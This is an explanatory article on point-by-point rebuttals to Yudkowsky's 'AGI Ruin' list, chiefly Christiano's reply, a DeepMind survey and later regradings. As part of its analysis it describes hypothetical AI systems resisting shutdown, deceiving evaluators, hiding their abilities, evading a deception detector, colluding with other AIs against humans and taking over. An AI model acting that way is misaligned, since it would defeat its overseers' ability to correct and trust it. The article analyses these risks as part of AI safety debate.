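# Point-by-Point Rebuttals to AI Catastrophe Arguments

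## What a point-by-point rebuttal is, and what it answers

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence will kill everyone on Earth if companies keep building it with anything like today's methods. Since 2022, several of their colleagues have published point-by-point rebuttals, in which they go through the argument claim by claim and note where they agree and disagree. The best-known target is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 numbered items. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system at least about as capable as humans at most intellectual work.

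Paul Christiano, who works on the same problem as Yudkowsky, replied that same month. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) begins with 19 agreements, several of them major concessions. Christiano wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that they could arrive soon, perhaps with no event beforehand that makes the danger obvious to everyone. He also accepted that alignment (making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend) has to work on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky had called this the source of practically all of the real lethality.

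Despite 19 substantial concessions to Yudkowsky, Christiano's odds are surprisingly far from his. Yudkowsky once told a reporter that there was a 99.5 percent chance of AI killing him, according to a 2025 New York Times article, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. In 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, a figure that *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks into its parts. His reply to Yudkowsky also listed 27 disagreements, "mostly stated without argument", which must account for some of the gap. For instance, he accepts the point about the first critical try, but expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it comes.

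### The vocabulary of the dispute

Most people in this dispute use the term AGI loosely. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) wrote that AGI may surpass human capabilities at a wide range of important tasks within decades, and he called an AI's goals misaligned when they are very undesirable from a human perspective. Superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

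Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. People call it fast or slow depending on its speed and smoothness, but these labels can mislead newcomers. For example, Christiano rejects the sudden jumps in capability that Yudkowsky expects, but he still thinks AI will probably go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, and he sees a real chance that it takes only months.

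Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is much lower than a perfectly good machine. He would settle for a powerful AGI that performs one task large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he wrote. He also thought the problem was solvable, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His claim is about what people are on course to achieve in practice, with the techniques they have and no second attempt. Showing that alignment is possible in principle, or that imperfect alignment would be enough, therefore does not rebut it.

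A crux is a question whose answer, if it changed, would change someone's conclusion. One crux in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), a survey of safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory, is whether AI capabilities will increase smoothly. A smooth rise would give researchers weaker systems to learn from before the dangerous ones arrive, so someone who changed their mind about it might well change their estimate of the danger.

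### What makes a reply point-by-point

In a point-by-point rebuttal, an author splits someone else's text into separable claims (the items) and publishes a judgement (the verdict) on each.

Writers vary in how strictly they follow the original list. In the DeepMind survey, eight researchers kept Yudkowsky's numbering and graded his items on a scale from agree to disagree. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong author lc, goes down the same list with a checkmark wherever there was little to add and a comment elsewhere. Christiano described his reply as only partially a response to the list, and he wrote 46 points of his own instead of answering Yudkowsky's 43 in order. He refers to only a few of the items by number, so nobody can count from his text how many he accepts. The later claim by lc that Christiano had signed on to "about half the list" was therefore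 an impression.

A verdict of "agree" also leaves open how much the item matters. The DeepMind researchers found that respondents often agreed with a claim as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how severe its implications were, and many of those cases ended up in the middle grades. In hindsight they thought it would have been better to collect two scores per item, one for whether the claim is true and one for how much it raises the probability of catastrophe if it is.

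Some essays attack only the conclusion. Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, pointed out that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe, from Malthus on population to the Y2K bug, and that Yudkowsky himself once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This is a fair reason to trust him less, but it doesn't refute any particular step of his reasoning. Shariatmadari granted that a person can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger and still be right. Someone who reads only this kind of objection cannot tell which of the 43 items the critic would accept.

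Speakers in a live debate respond to particular steps of an argument, but only the ones that come up. Few listeners notice when a debater skips an awkward point, whereas a gap in a numbered reply is easy to see. However, the target of a written reply can't interrupt to correct a misreading. Christiano objected to item 13 on the grounds that researchers could study deceptive AI behaviour in advance. Four years later, lc noticed that Yudkowsky had already allowed for this in the item itself, where he describes deliberately producing such problems early but doubts that this would catch all the dangerous ones. The mistake was published, but readers could find it by comparing the reply with the item it answered.

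The format also requires a text that a critic can divide into points, but the case for AI catastrophe has many authors. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) has 19 entries, including academic books, a Vox article and a forum comment. One entry is by Christiano, so his reply comes from someone who has argued for the risk himself. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the AI safety community gives its critics "no standard argument to respond to". They chose to respond to Yudkowsky because he is that community's central figure.

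Yudkowsky wrote a numbered list for much the same reason his critics wanted one. Readers came to him with different ideas about why people would survive AGI, and each wanted a different objection answered first. He had tried several times to write a well-organised version and failed, so he published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Critics could then refer to its 43 points by number.

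### From the 2022 list to the 2026 regrading

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI. On 1 April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He gave the reasons that June in *AGI Ruin*.

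Christiano posted his reply on 19 June 2022. He was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him the previous December, and had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. He therefore had first-hand experience of the kind of work that Yudkowsky was calling hopeless.

Victoria Krakovna posted the DeepMind survey on 12 August 2022 and added it in November to a collection, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). According to the introduction to the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, she is a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks to humanity. The eight respondents stayed anonymous and spoke for themselves, not for the company.

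Three years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. The book uses chapters and parables instead of the list's numbered points, so reviewers had to divide the argument into points themselves. Kraus, writing for the legal and security publication Lawfare on 5 December 2025, reduced the case to three questions that he considered open. Barnett and his co-authors had published their reply ten days earlier.

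In April 2026 lc reviewed the original list against four years of progress in AI. The outcome resembles Christiano's. lc, who is not an alignment researcher, still agreed with most of the post but came away with a "distinctly negative impression" of Yudkowsky's perspective. In lc's view, too many of the items depend on adjectives such as "sufficiently powerful" that nobody has defined precisely. A reader can accept such a claim without learning much about what happens next.

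### What a doom estimate has to specify

A doom estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People often quote it as a bare number, but Christiano's figures from 2023 show how little that conveys, since he gave several at one time.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
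| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Most humans die in that period because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. He warned readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, because his answer changed from day to day.

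Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent was about AI killing people, so the 11% is the nearest match, and it puts the two men further apart than the 22% suggested. If "doom" means that the future goes irreversibly wrong, the nearest match is the 46%, which puts them a good deal closer, though much of that 46% involves no AI takeover.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe also depend on the deadline. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) reports a survey of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. The estimate for 2100 is 24 times the estimate for 2030, with no change of opinion about AI.

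Estimates also depend on what they assume. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build assumes that people will try to prevent one. When a commenter asked about a world in which they don't, he raised the figure to about 50%, and added that he wasn't sure such a world was coherent. The title of the 2025 book is a conditional, and someone could accept it and still give a low doom estimate because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

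The 17.42% estimate combines its author's judgement with that of superforecasters. The author gave verdicts on 11 claims, each of which would block the path to doom if it were true, and multiplying them out produced 42.22%. The author then gave the superforecasters' 2050 median a weight of 60%, which lowered the estimate to 17.42% without changing any of the 11 verdicts.

Yudkowsky himself dislikes the practice of quoting p(doom). In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”* reproduces, he complained that the estimates ought to be conditional on what people do, that most people who quote them have no training in calibration, and that the number serves socially as a kind of astrological sign. He noted that "people with the same numbers may have wildly different models". Two people might both say 20%, one because she thinks alignment will probably turn out easy, the other because he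 thinks it nearly hopeless but expects a worldwide ban. They would disagree about almost every item on the 2022 list. Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters objected that this question is hardly clearer, because it doesn't specify whose policy it means or how small the risk must be to count as prevention.

Christiano and Yudkowsky are still far apart. Christiano is below 50% on every line of the table, while Yudkowsky is close to certain. This leaves open what a reader can learn from dozens of separate verdicts that a single percentage would not show. It also leaves open why, after four years of such replies, people who accept many of the same items still give very different estimates.

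## How the 43-item list of 2022 is built

Yudkowsky opens *AGI Ruin* with three preliminary points, numbered −3 to −1 to keep them apart from the 43 items. In point −3, he assumes that readers accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality is the view that an AI of any level of intelligence could have practically any goal. Instrumental convergence is the view that gaining resources and staying switched on will usually help an AI reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. He says that readers who doubt either idea need a different introduction. Two premises of the case therefore have no item number, and a critic who rejects one of them has no numbered item to dispute. MIRI addressed this in its own edition of the list, last updated in May 2025, by explaining both ideas at the start.

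In point −1, Yudkowsky grants that people could overcome every difficulty on the list if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. For decades, he notes, most neural networks used a complicated and fragile function, the sigmoid, until researchers found that a very simple one (keep the number if it is positive, otherwise output zero) worked much better. He expects people to lack the time and retries to make similar discoveries in alignment, so their methods will still be complicated and fragile, like the sigmoid, when they face the first dangerous AI.

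Yudkowsky published the list in a disorganised state because the alternative was publishing nothing. In item 41 he added that some of his analysis was bound to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction".

### Items 1–9: a dangerous AI and a single attempt

In the first nine items, Yudkowsky mainly claims that somebody will run an AI capable of killing everyone, and that it has to be aligned by then. Item 1 concerns AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed everything people knew about Go after a day or so of playing against itself. He concludes that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. In item 2 he argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would need only a modest connection to the world, such as email, to become unstoppable. His example is an AI that orders proteins from a laboratory and persuades someone to mix them, which starts a chain of ever more capable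 microscopic machines. He calls this a lower bound on what such an AI could do. A critic who rejects the nanotechnology example as far-fetched still has to answer the general claim.

In item 3, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try, because an unaligned AI above some level of capability would kill everybody and leave no one to learn from the mistake. He lists several kinds of AI that would be that capable, including one that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines. He accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first.

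Four years later, Yudkowsky thought people were still misreading this item. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) explains it through the example of Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it in person, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. That cut off the radio link they needed to correct the error, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky claims that lessons from AIs that can't kill everyone may fail on one that can. He says he isn't claiming that a superintelligence would win instantly, or that nothing can be learned from earlier AIs.

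A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that this leaves a disagreement about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Neither the lander nor Yudkowsky's other examples can settle that for AI. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had been answering the 2022 wording, so his objection could look like a misreading only in light of an explanation written later.

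### The chain from item 4 to item 9

Five of the first nine items form a single argument, and each step needs the one before it.

- **Item 4.** People can't just decide not to build AGI. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, Yudkowsky wrote, five others will be able to as well.
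- **Item 5.** A cautious developer therefore can't build a weak, safe AI and declare victory, because somebody else will build a stronger one. A sponge is very safe too, he remarked, but building a sponge doesn't stop anyone.
- **Item 6.** The first developers to have AGI must therefore use it to stop the rest. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act, and his usual example is "burn all GPUs". He doesn't recommend doing it. He chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power the task would take.
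- **Item 7.** No AI too weak to be dangerous could perform such an act. If the job were within reach of ordinary human ability, people could do it now, without waiting for AI.
- **Item 9.** The developers must therefore run a system that could kill everyone and rely on having designed it not to. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the conditions that keep it stable.

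Item 6 makes many readers uncomfortable. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* reorganised the list for quicker reading, and a commenter advised cutting the pivotal act because it would disturb policymakers. The author removed the example of burning GPUs but kept the rest of the passage as a key part of the original. That was right, because without item 6 readers could not see why a careful developer would run the system described in item 9. MIRI's edition also keeps the pivotal act, but uses the milder term "pivotal use" in items 6 and 7.

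If item 4 is false and governments can stop everyone from building AGI for as long as necessary, no rival will build the stronger system described in item 5, so nobody needs the pivotal act in item 6. Item 7 might still be true, but it would no longer matter, and nobody would be forced to run the system in item 9. Some later items would weaken too. In item 26, for instance, Yudkowsky argues that detecting a murderous plan inside an AI only means that a less careful company destroys the world two years later, which assumes that item 4 is true.

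Denying item 4 leaves much of the list intact, however. A ban could let people avoid the first critical try, but it would not make an AI easier to align or the try less dangerous for anyone who made it. Yudkowsky says in item 4 itself that a single attempt would be a terrible threat to humanity even with unlimited time to prepare.

He also left an exception in item 4, where he argues that joint restraint by the big developers only delays the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. MIRI now hopes for something close to that. *The Problem*, a later statement of its case, says the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence at all, and Yudkowsky titled an April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. A critic who answers item 4 by proposing a worldwide halt is now close to repeating MIRI's own advice.

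### Items 10–15: from safe conditions to dangerous ones

Developers normally train an AI by running it, scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better. According to item 10, they can't do this with outputs that would kill the people scoring them. They have to train the AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, or in settings where it can do no harm, and then hope that its good behaviour carries over. In machine learning, a difference between the conditions of training and use is called a distributional shift, and the main claim of this part of the list is that alignment has to hold across an enormous one.

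Item 14 describes the hardest case, in which an AI can't weigh a real opportunity to overpower its makers until it has one, and by then it is already dangerous. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity earlier, but Yudkowsky expects the behavior they train this way to break once the AI is far more intelligent. He later compared this to lending someone ten dollars, which won't show whether you can trust them with a billion. Item 15 adds that capabilities may rise quickly, in which case many safeguards could fail at about the same time.

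### Items 16–24: what training puts into an AI

These nine items are about whether developers can give an AI the goals they intend, even in principle, with current methods. Item 16 starts from the loss function, the formula that measures how badly an AI is doing during training. Training adjusts the AI until the loss is low. Yudkowsky claims that this doesn't create an AI that contains a copy of the formula and keeps pursuing it in new circumstances. Many different inner goals could produce a low loss in training and then lead to different behavior elsewhere.

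Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on one simple criterion, how many copies of their genes they passed on through themselves and their relatives. Yet people don't pursue that, and they invented contraception once they had the technology. He describes this as the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence. It is a single case, and a critic can argue that training a neural network is too different from natural selection for the comparison to be informative. But the critic would still need another reason to think that training instils the goal it rewards. The item refutes an assumption behind many hopeful proposals, though it doesn't show by itself that a trained AI would have lethal goals.

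Items 17 to 20 concern the signals that developers train on. For example, human raters make systematic errors, so an AI that learned to please them perfectly would have learned those errors too. In items 21 and 22, Yudkowsky argues that capabilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does. Training can correct an AI's false beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions, but an AI with a bad goal can behave perfectly on every test.

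Item 23 is about corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky calls this unnatural for anything that plans towards a goal, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people switch it off without trying to get itself switched off. If the agent prefers to keep running, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch, but if its designers make shutdown more attractive, it has a reason to press the switch itself.

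In item 24 he compares corrigibility to training a system on arithmetic until it understands addition, then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on new ones. The only alternative he considers is an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody ever needs to stop it. He thinks this would be even harder to achieve on a first attempt.

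### Items 25–36: watching the AI, and other schemes

Interpretability research looks inside AI systems, which could help developers who can't be sure what they have trained. In items 25 to 33, Yudkowsky mainly argues that it won't be good enough to rely on. Item 25 is that nobody knows what is going on inside a large neural network. Item 27 would hold even if someone found out. Suppose developers build a detector for thoughts about deceiving them and train the AI until the detector stops finding any. This training rewards the AI for having fewer such thoughts, but also for having them in a form the detector misses.

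In items 28 to 30 he argues that people couldn't check a superhuman plan by reading it, because an AI they could fully check would be too weak to do what they needed, including any pivotal act. These items therefore also depend on the chain of argument that begins at item 4.

Items 34 to 36 cover three other proposals: maintaining a balance among many superintelligences, setting AIs to police one another, and locking an AI in a "box" with limited contact with people. In item 35's example, one AI designs a piece of nanotechnology and another checks the design for dangers. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants paperclips. If the checker can verify a promise from the designer to split the universe in return for approval, both gain by deceiving the humans, even though developers might expect their different goals to make each expose the other.

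### Items 37–43: the state of the field

The last seven items are about the people working on AI safety. Yudkowsky argues that the field isn't making real progress and couldn't recognise it if it did, and that nobody has a workable plan. Item 37 explains why he doesn't expect experience to fix this. In most fields, optimistic newcomers fail, learn how hard the problem is and become the cynical veterans who warn the next generation. AI won't have such veterans if the first major failure kills everyone.

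Several items are about Yudkowsky himself. He says he worked out the dangers unprompted, and takes it as a bad sign that he was still the one writing the list. MIRI left those remarks out of its edition, which keeps items 1 to 36 numbered but reduces the last part to a few unnumbered paragraphs. The omission doesn't weaken the technical argument, because showing that Yudkowsky badly overrates his own importance would not refute item 16. His claims about progress and plans matter more, since the list is about what people will manage in time.

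### Four kinds of item

The items also differ in what it would take to refute them.

| Kind of claim | Examples | What a critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Human raters make systematic errors (20) | Contrary evidence |
| Conditional | AIs can't police one another if they can make verifiable deals (35) | A case where the condition holds and the result doesn't, or a reason why the condition won't arise |
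| Current knowledge | Nobody can see what a network is thinking (25) | A method that works |
| Judgment of researchers | The safety field makes no real progress (38) | A defence of particular work |

lc's complaint about undefined adjectives applies most to the conditional items. For example, someone can accept item 2, which is about systems with "sufficiently high cognitive powers", and still expect no such system for a century. Claims about current knowledge can become outdated, so a verdict on one needs a date. Forecasts, such as item 15's prediction of fast capability gains, are also factual claims, but in 2022 a critic could only give reasons to expect a different outcome.

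Some items mix several kinds of statement, so a single "agree" or "disagree" doesn't show which part the respondent had in mind. Item 23 combines a general claim about goal-directed reasoning, a report that MIRI had failed to find a formula, and a guess that some objections to being shut down will occur only to very intelligent AIs. A new formula would address the reported failure but not the guess. In item 7, Yudkowsky concludes that no weak pivotal act exists because nobody has named one. That is good evidence only if people have searched well, so a critic could agree that nobody has named one and still reject the conclusion.

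### Bensinger's ten points

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had been sending people to the 2022 list, but he found it relatively long and more concerned with specific technical problems than with "the basics". In April 2023 he set out the basics in *The Basic Reasons I Expect AGI Ruin*:

1. An AI that matches people at science and engineering will probably surpass them by a wide margin almost at once.
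2. The danger lies in plans themselves. Most plans that would achieve something superhumanly ambitious also involve seizing resources and removing threats.
3. Machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans are more like random picks from all the plans that work than like those of brilliant humans.
4. Human values depend on complicated machinery in the brain, so raising an AI like a child won't reproduce them.
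5. Such an AI could well be 5 or 15 years away, and probably isn't 50.
6. Nobody knows how to align it, and researchers don't seem to have a much better idea than they had ten years earlier.
7. Complex new software usually goes wrong in unexpected ways, so pessimism is the right starting point.
8. Neither the machine learning field nor the wider world is taking the problem seriously.
9. Developers can't see inside current systems, and mostly train them on behaviour that stands in for what they really want.
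10. A civilisation that could do this safely would have abilities far beyond ours, such as checking that an AI designing nanotechnology is thinking only about one particular room.

Point 2 of Bensinger's version is an argument for instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky had assumed. Point 5, on AGI timelines, is also new. Yudkowsky's 43 items contain no date for AGI, so a reader who expects it to take centuries would have nowhere to say so, yet Bensinger wrote that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that it was 200 years away. Bensinger's version has no separate point for the first critical try or the pivotal act, so a strong reply to Yudkowsky's item 6, on the pivotal act, would have no obvious place there.

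A few weeks later Bensinger divided the case again, because the philosopher David Chalmers had asked for an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) has five premises. The first three are that, without breakthroughs, (1) early AGIs that don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can, (2) early AGIs won't value human survival, and (3) developers will make them capable enough to succeed. The last two are that (4) ruin is very likely if no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first, and (5) no such breakthrough will. Bensinger warned that people's real reasons for expecting ruin are many separate lines of evidence, not a neat deduction.

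Bensinger also noted which of Yudkowsky's items support which premise. He cites 26 of the 43 (items 3, 5, 6, 10 and 12 to 33) for one part of premise 2, that developers won't manage to give early AGIs goals good enough to prevent a catastrophe. He cites only items 1 and 2 for the claim that early AGIs could be powerful enough to kill everyone. If a reader rejected those two, his conclusion would no longer follow, even if the reader accepted all 26.

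## Paul Christiano's 19 agreements and 27 disagreements

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano mentions only four of Yudkowsky's 43 items by number (11, 13, 35 and 41), so readers have to match the rest to his points by content. After his two lists, he closes with his opinion of how Yudkowsky reasons.

The same item can appear on both of Christiano's lists. For example, he accepts the conclusion of item 16 but rejects Yudkowsky's supporting comparison with evolution. Many of his disagreements are also about confidence. He calls Yudkowsky overconfident in five of the 27, and sometimes grants that the claim itself may be right. In disagreement 20, he finds it "fairly plausible" that developers can't get powerful AI by training it to imitate human thoughts, as Yudkowsky believes. But after five years of progress in language models, he puts the odds at something like 50-50.

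### What Christiano concedes

Six of the agreements (1, 2, 7, 8, 10 and 11) concern the danger itself. Christiano sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. He complains that people keep replacing this scenario with duller stories that fit their picture of the world. He also expects AI to become wildly superhuman, with no strong technological hurdle around the human level. He thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping control of its future if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were already running on a server farm. He offers little rebuttal of items 1 and 2 here.

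He is about as gloomy about institutions (agreements 3, 5, 6, 12 and 13). Even if everyone agreed that powerful AI was risky, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. A ban would require a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he thought it 50-50 whether humanity would rise to a new problem with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. A commenter noted that early government responses to COVID ranged from highly incompetent in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan, and so saw a decent chance of a somewhat productive response to AI.

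The technical concessions (14 to 16) are more surprising from a critic. A reward function is the rule that scores an AI's behaviour during training. Christiano thinks people probably can't physically build a reward function that they would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as possible. One reason might be that such an AI could take over the sensor or computer that produces the score. He is most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter alongside the AI.

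In agreement 15, Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's claim that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward. He adds that, above some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of goals would all score well in training, because scoring well is how an AI keeps its influence. A developer could not tell these AIs apart by their scores. He also doesn't expect examples of niceness to fix this, because an AI trained on them is more likely to learn to predict whatever process produced the examples, mistakes included, than to pick up a general habit of being nice.

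The other five agreements (4, 9, 17, 18 and 19) are about alignment research. Many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems. No current plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time.

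Christiano also adds difficulties of his own. Yudkowsky suggested in item 41 that other people's failure to write such a list showed that they were unlikely to contribute much. Christiano replied that others were making more careful arguments elsewhere, and pointed to the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. He counted at least ten difficulties in the report of the same type and severity as Yudkowsky's roughly 20 technical ones. About half overlap with Yudkowsky's, and he considers the rest, if anything, more important. One is that an AI could take bad actions whose consequences people can't recognise for many years.

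Someone can believe all this and still expect humanity to survive, because most of the agreements are about what could happen. Christiano words them with phrases like "a good chance", "could plausibly" and "a real chance". Someone who thinks there is a 20% risk of losing control to AI could agree with all 19. To justify near-certainty of doom, Yudkowsky also has to show that every way of avoiding it will probably fail, and most of the disagreements are about that claim.

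### Learning before the critical try

In disagreement 1, Christiano says Yudkowsky switches between two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can already use trial and error to work on toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding the inside of an AI that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. Christiano thinks having a single critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, because nothing forces companies to do this work first, but has much less effect on the scientific problem.

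This is partly unfair as a criticism of item 3, where Yudkowsky grants that people can learn from weaker systems. He argues in items 10 to 15 that the lessons may not carry over to stronger ones, so an answer needs some reason to expect that they will. Christiano offers one in disagreement 9, where he expects developers to keep training AI as its intelligence gradually rises, so alignment would not have to survive a drastic jump.

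Commenters tried to find a middle position. One suggested that even a maximally competent civilisation that learned everything it could from early experiments would rule out only the really embarrassing failures, and that unforeseen, irrecoverable ones could still happen occasionally. Another pointed out that researchers can study only analogies to the AI they are worried about, and that these analogies may fail at the boundary between AIs that would lose a fight with humanity and AIs that would win. These objections reduce the value of early experiments but don't eliminate it, and Christiano's argument requires that value to be fairly high.

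In disagreement 16, Christiano applies the same thought to deception, one of the problems that Yudkowsky says in item 13 may not appear in advance. His first reply is that researchers can study deception early, which lc found Yudkowsky had already allowed for.

Christiano has a second argument, which still holds after the correction. Even if deception hides other problems, everyone dies anyway if researchers fail to solve deception, and if they solve it, the other problems become visible and can be studied. He concludes that the hiding doesn't really affect the overall probability of success.

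This works only if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. A fix might remove every kind of deception they know how to test for but leave another kind in place. They would then think they could see all the remaining problems when some were still hidden. In item 27, on training against a detector of deceptive thoughts, Yudkowsky describes one way this could happen.

In disagreement 3, Christiano gives a reason to doubt that an AI would hide its abilities and lie in wait. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that holds back. He concludes that people will see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design advanced nanotechnology. A commenter replied that this slightly less impressive work might require the same strategic thinking as concealment, and that such thinking might arrive suddenly. The commenter thought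 the reverse was just as possible.

### Methods that nobody has designed yet

Disagreement 13 is about what it takes to show that a line of research will fail. Christiano says the claim that a project can succeed has an "existential quantifier", a term from logic that here means only one version of the project has to work, and future researchers get to choose that version. Yudkowsky often objects to a particular version, such as using interpretability tools during training. Christiano thinks a critic should at least answer the strongest existing versions, and then ask whether the objections will still be hard to overcome once people know more.

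Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of a double standard. He says Yudkowsky readily assumes that a future AI would find some way to cause trouble, even if nobody can say what it is, but doesn't give future human researchers the same credit. A superhuman AI would presumably be better than people at finding ways to do things, but Christiano thinks Yudkowsky mistakes this difference of degree for a difference in kind and overestimates its size.

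Items 26 and 27 are a good test of this. Researchers could avoid the problem in item 27 by keeping the detector out of training and using it only as an alarm. Yudkowsky's answer is item 26, that the alarm wouldn't stop a less careful company. The two items cover two uses of the detector but don't rule out others, such as comparing many training methods to learn which ones set off the alarm less often (although choosing methods that way would also select, to some extent, for models that evade the detector).

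Disagreement 13 could protect almost any project from criticism, since future researchers might always find the right details. It also has less force against items aimed at a whole class of methods, such as item 23, where Yudkowsky argues that planning towards any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being shut down. Christiano replies in disagreement 11 that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence, because MIRI would probably also fail on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. That is a fair answer to the part of item 23 about MIRI's attempt, but it doesn't address the general argument about planning. In disagreement 8, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's reasoning on that subject too sloppy to support its conclusions, but he doesn't show where it goes wrong.

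The two men also differ on whether the lack of a plan is a bad sign. Yudkowsky expects any world that survives to have had a written plan decades earlier. In disagreement 26, Christiano says he doesn't think surviving worlds have plans of that sort. One commenter gave the example of the Wright brothers, who built an aeroplane without what Yudkowsky would count as a plan. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Wright brothers could crash a glider and try again.

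### Breeding instead of evolution

In disagreement 18, Christiano calls human evolution, which Yudkowsky uses as evidence for item 16, a relatively weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy. If someone were actively breeding humans to be corrigible and friendly, he thinks they would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding at every stage, he thinks it would plausibly break down only very far beyond current human abilities.

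Christiano accepts the main claim of item 16 and disputes only the evidence for it, but his analogy to dog breeding changes the argument that follows. Someone reasoning from evolution will expect the trained goal to diverge from the intended one as soon as conditions change much, while someone reasoning from dog breeding will expect selection to work well enough in many cases, up to a point, and will want to know where that point is. Yudkowsky's argument requires friendliness to fail before AI can do the work that would end the danger, whereas Christiano's requires it to last until then.

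Breeding can't establish where that point is, and Christiano calls the conclusion it suggests "much more tentative". Nobody has bred humans for friendliness, and dog breeders start with an animal that already has social instincts, which an untrained neural network lacks. One commenter who agreed with almost everything else in the post was pretty uncertain what to expect from the thought experiment.

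### Can people check an AI's work?

According to items 28 to 30, people couldn't check a superhuman plan by reading it. Christiano answers in disagreement 19 that checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. For example, a mathematician can often follow a proof that she could never have found. If this holds for alignment research, people could leave much of the hard work to AIs and judge the results.

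Several commenters disputed this. One argued that in many fields the difficulty is knowing which questions to ask, and that a person needs as much expertise to check an answer as to produce it. Another, with a background in software, said that writing a program that seems to work is almost always far easier than proving that it does. The comments also included the example of Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

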